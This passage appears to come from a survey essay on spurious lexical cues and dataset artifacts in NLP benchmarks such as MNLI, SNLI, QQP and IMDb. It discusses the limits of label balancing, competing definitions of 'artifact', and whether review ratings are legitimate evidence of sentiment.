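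Newer work still groups the two kinds together. Ravuru and Srivastava list word overlap and negation among the spurious features of MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs. Their edits to three overlap features lowered the models' probability of "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. The edits are meant to preserve the meaning, so the drop suggests that the models rely too much on overlap, although a model could hardly do the task without using which words the two sentences share.

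### The limits of balancing

If single-word correlations are the problem, an obvious remedy is to add, remove or reweight texts until no word predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can't remove every misleading pattern without also removing what a model should learn. They begin with four training texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
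| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so every word has a purity of 50%. But each pair of words has a purity of 100%, and a program can get all four texts right by memorising the pairs. It would then label "not very good" positive because that phrase contains "very good", and it could only guess the label of "good" on its own.

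Balancing the pairs as well would require longer texts in which "very good" is negative as often as positive. The same argument then applies to groups of three words, and so on up to the entire text. Balancing entire texts means giving identical texts both labels equally often, which leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the misleading patterns and keep the useful ones.

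They also doubt that such a point would be desirable. People routinely fill gaps in a text with default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is pleased. The assumption is sometimes wrong, but a reader without it would understand less. A model trained on data balanced to remove such associations would lack these defaults. They think models should not use social stereotypes as defaults, however.

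Defaults can also make a model overconfident. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model trained on film passages the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." A reader can't tell from this whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, and three explanation methods all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model that could abstain or ask for more information.

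*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023), which shares two authors with *Competency Problems*, tried balancing at scale. It weighted each training example in SNLI to bring the labels for 3,866 words closer to an even split, and did the same for QQP, a dataset of Quora question pairs. The table shows the average distance from the target label shares, where lower is better. The figures for word pairs come from 200 randomly chosen pairs.

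| | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

As the four-text example would suggest, balancing single words made word pairs less balanced. RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted data were still clearly more accurate when a text had the label its words usually go with. Serrano and colleagues also narrowed the original claim that no word should be informative. They applied it only to sentence pairs and duplicate questions, where they considered it "relatively uncontroversial", and not to sentiment.

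Balancing labels is more promising for irrelevant cues. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to some MNLI examples, balanced the labels, and trained RoBERTa only on examples with the marks. The model did about as well on examples without them. When they did the same with word overlap, a model trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, because the two groups require different knowledge. By analogy, balancing the labels of reviews that mention Uwe Boll could teach a classifier to ignore his name, but balancing the labels of reviews that contain "not" wouldn't teach it how negation works.

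Part of the disagreement comes from discussing training and test data together. Gardner and colleagues want balanced data for testing and "presumably" for training, while Schwartz and Stanovsky's objection that balancing removes useful knowledge applies mainly to training. A model that has already learned that "amazing" is usually praise keeps that knowledge when it is tested on balanced data.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, remove the counter-examples they can identify to a dataset's biased patterns from the training set and test only on counter-examples, so a model must overcome those patterns to do well. On four datasets of sentence or question pairs, accuracy fell by an average of 10 to 32 percentage points, depending on how they identified the counter-examples. They recommend splitting existing datasets this way, but not collecting biased data on purpose.

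### Five cues under four definitions

The next table applies the definitions to five cues, treating each phrase as a single feature. In the first three columns of answers, "yes" supports calling the cue an artifact. Under Eisenstein's position, a cue must have a "yes" in both of the first two columns to count as one.

| Cue | Gardner and colleagues: does it predict the label alone? | Eisenstein: would the label survive a change to it? | Pezeshkpour and colleagues: would the correlation vanish in ideal data? | Joshi and colleagues: what kind of cue is it? |
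|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | yes | no in a short review, often yes in a long one | no | often necessary in a short review |
| "4/10" | yes | disputed | yes if the ideal text states no verdict, otherwise no | close to sufficient, unless the prose contradicts it |
| "Uwe Boll" | yes | yes, unless the name is an insult | depends on whether directors keep their reputations | irrelevant |
| "90 minutes" | yes | yes for a running time, perhaps not for a complaint | probably not, if bored viewers often mention length | mostly irrelevant |
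| "his wife" (SUBJ) | yes | yes | yes for general writing, less clearly for film reviews | irrelevant |

These answers are judgements, since none of the four papers covers this list. The clearest artifacts are "Uwe Boll" and "his wife", because replacing either with another name or relative would rarely turn praise into complaint or fact into opinion. For "90 minutes", the answer depends on the sentence. "The film runs for 90 minutes" states a fact, while "I want my 90 minutes back" is a complaint, and a count of the phrase includes both uses.

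Friedman and colleagues avoid choosing a definition of "artifact". They aim to list the patterns in a dataset and let its users decide which are undesirable. That is sensible for a method of discovery, but it means a cue's high rank on their list doesn't show that it is an artifact.

### Whether a rating is legitimate evidence

The strongest reason to accept ratings as legitimate evidence of sentiment is that they state the reviewer's verdict. "4/10" conveys disapproval more directly than most adjectives, and a careful reader would take it into account. The paid editors who reversed the sentiment of IMDb reviews evidently saw ratings as part of what a review expresses, since they often changed them.

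Ratings also predict sentiment more reliably than names when the subject changes. A score of "4/10" is poor for a film, a book or a hotel, but a director whose earlier films got bad reviews can still make a good one.

A strict causal definition doesn't clearly exclude scores typed in reviews either. The score that a reviewer types and the score that IMDb stores both come from the same opinion, so neither causes the other. Bell and Wang describe a similar case in which the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the tidal range reliably predicts the brightness without causing it. If a common cause were enough to make a cue spurious, the reviewer's prose would be spurious too, because it comes from the same opinion.

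The argument for treating ratings as artifacts is that IMDb is supposed to test whether a program can work out an opinion from what someone has written. Ratings have high sufficiency, so a program that finds "4/10" can give the right answer without interpreting the plot description, the faint praise or the sarcasm. Its score will then overstate how well it would do on reviews without numbers. In the edits described earlier, reversing the rating changed about a third of BERT's predictions, which shows that a number can outweigh the prose.

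Both arguments can be right because they apply to different uses of a classifier. A company that wants to sort customer reviews should let its classifier use ratings, much as Gardner and colleagues accept the word "amazing" for that purpose. A researcher who wants to measure how well a program interprets prose should remove the ratings, as Pang and colleagues did in 2002. But the researcher would then also have to find and drop the mixed reviews whose verdict is clear only from the rating.
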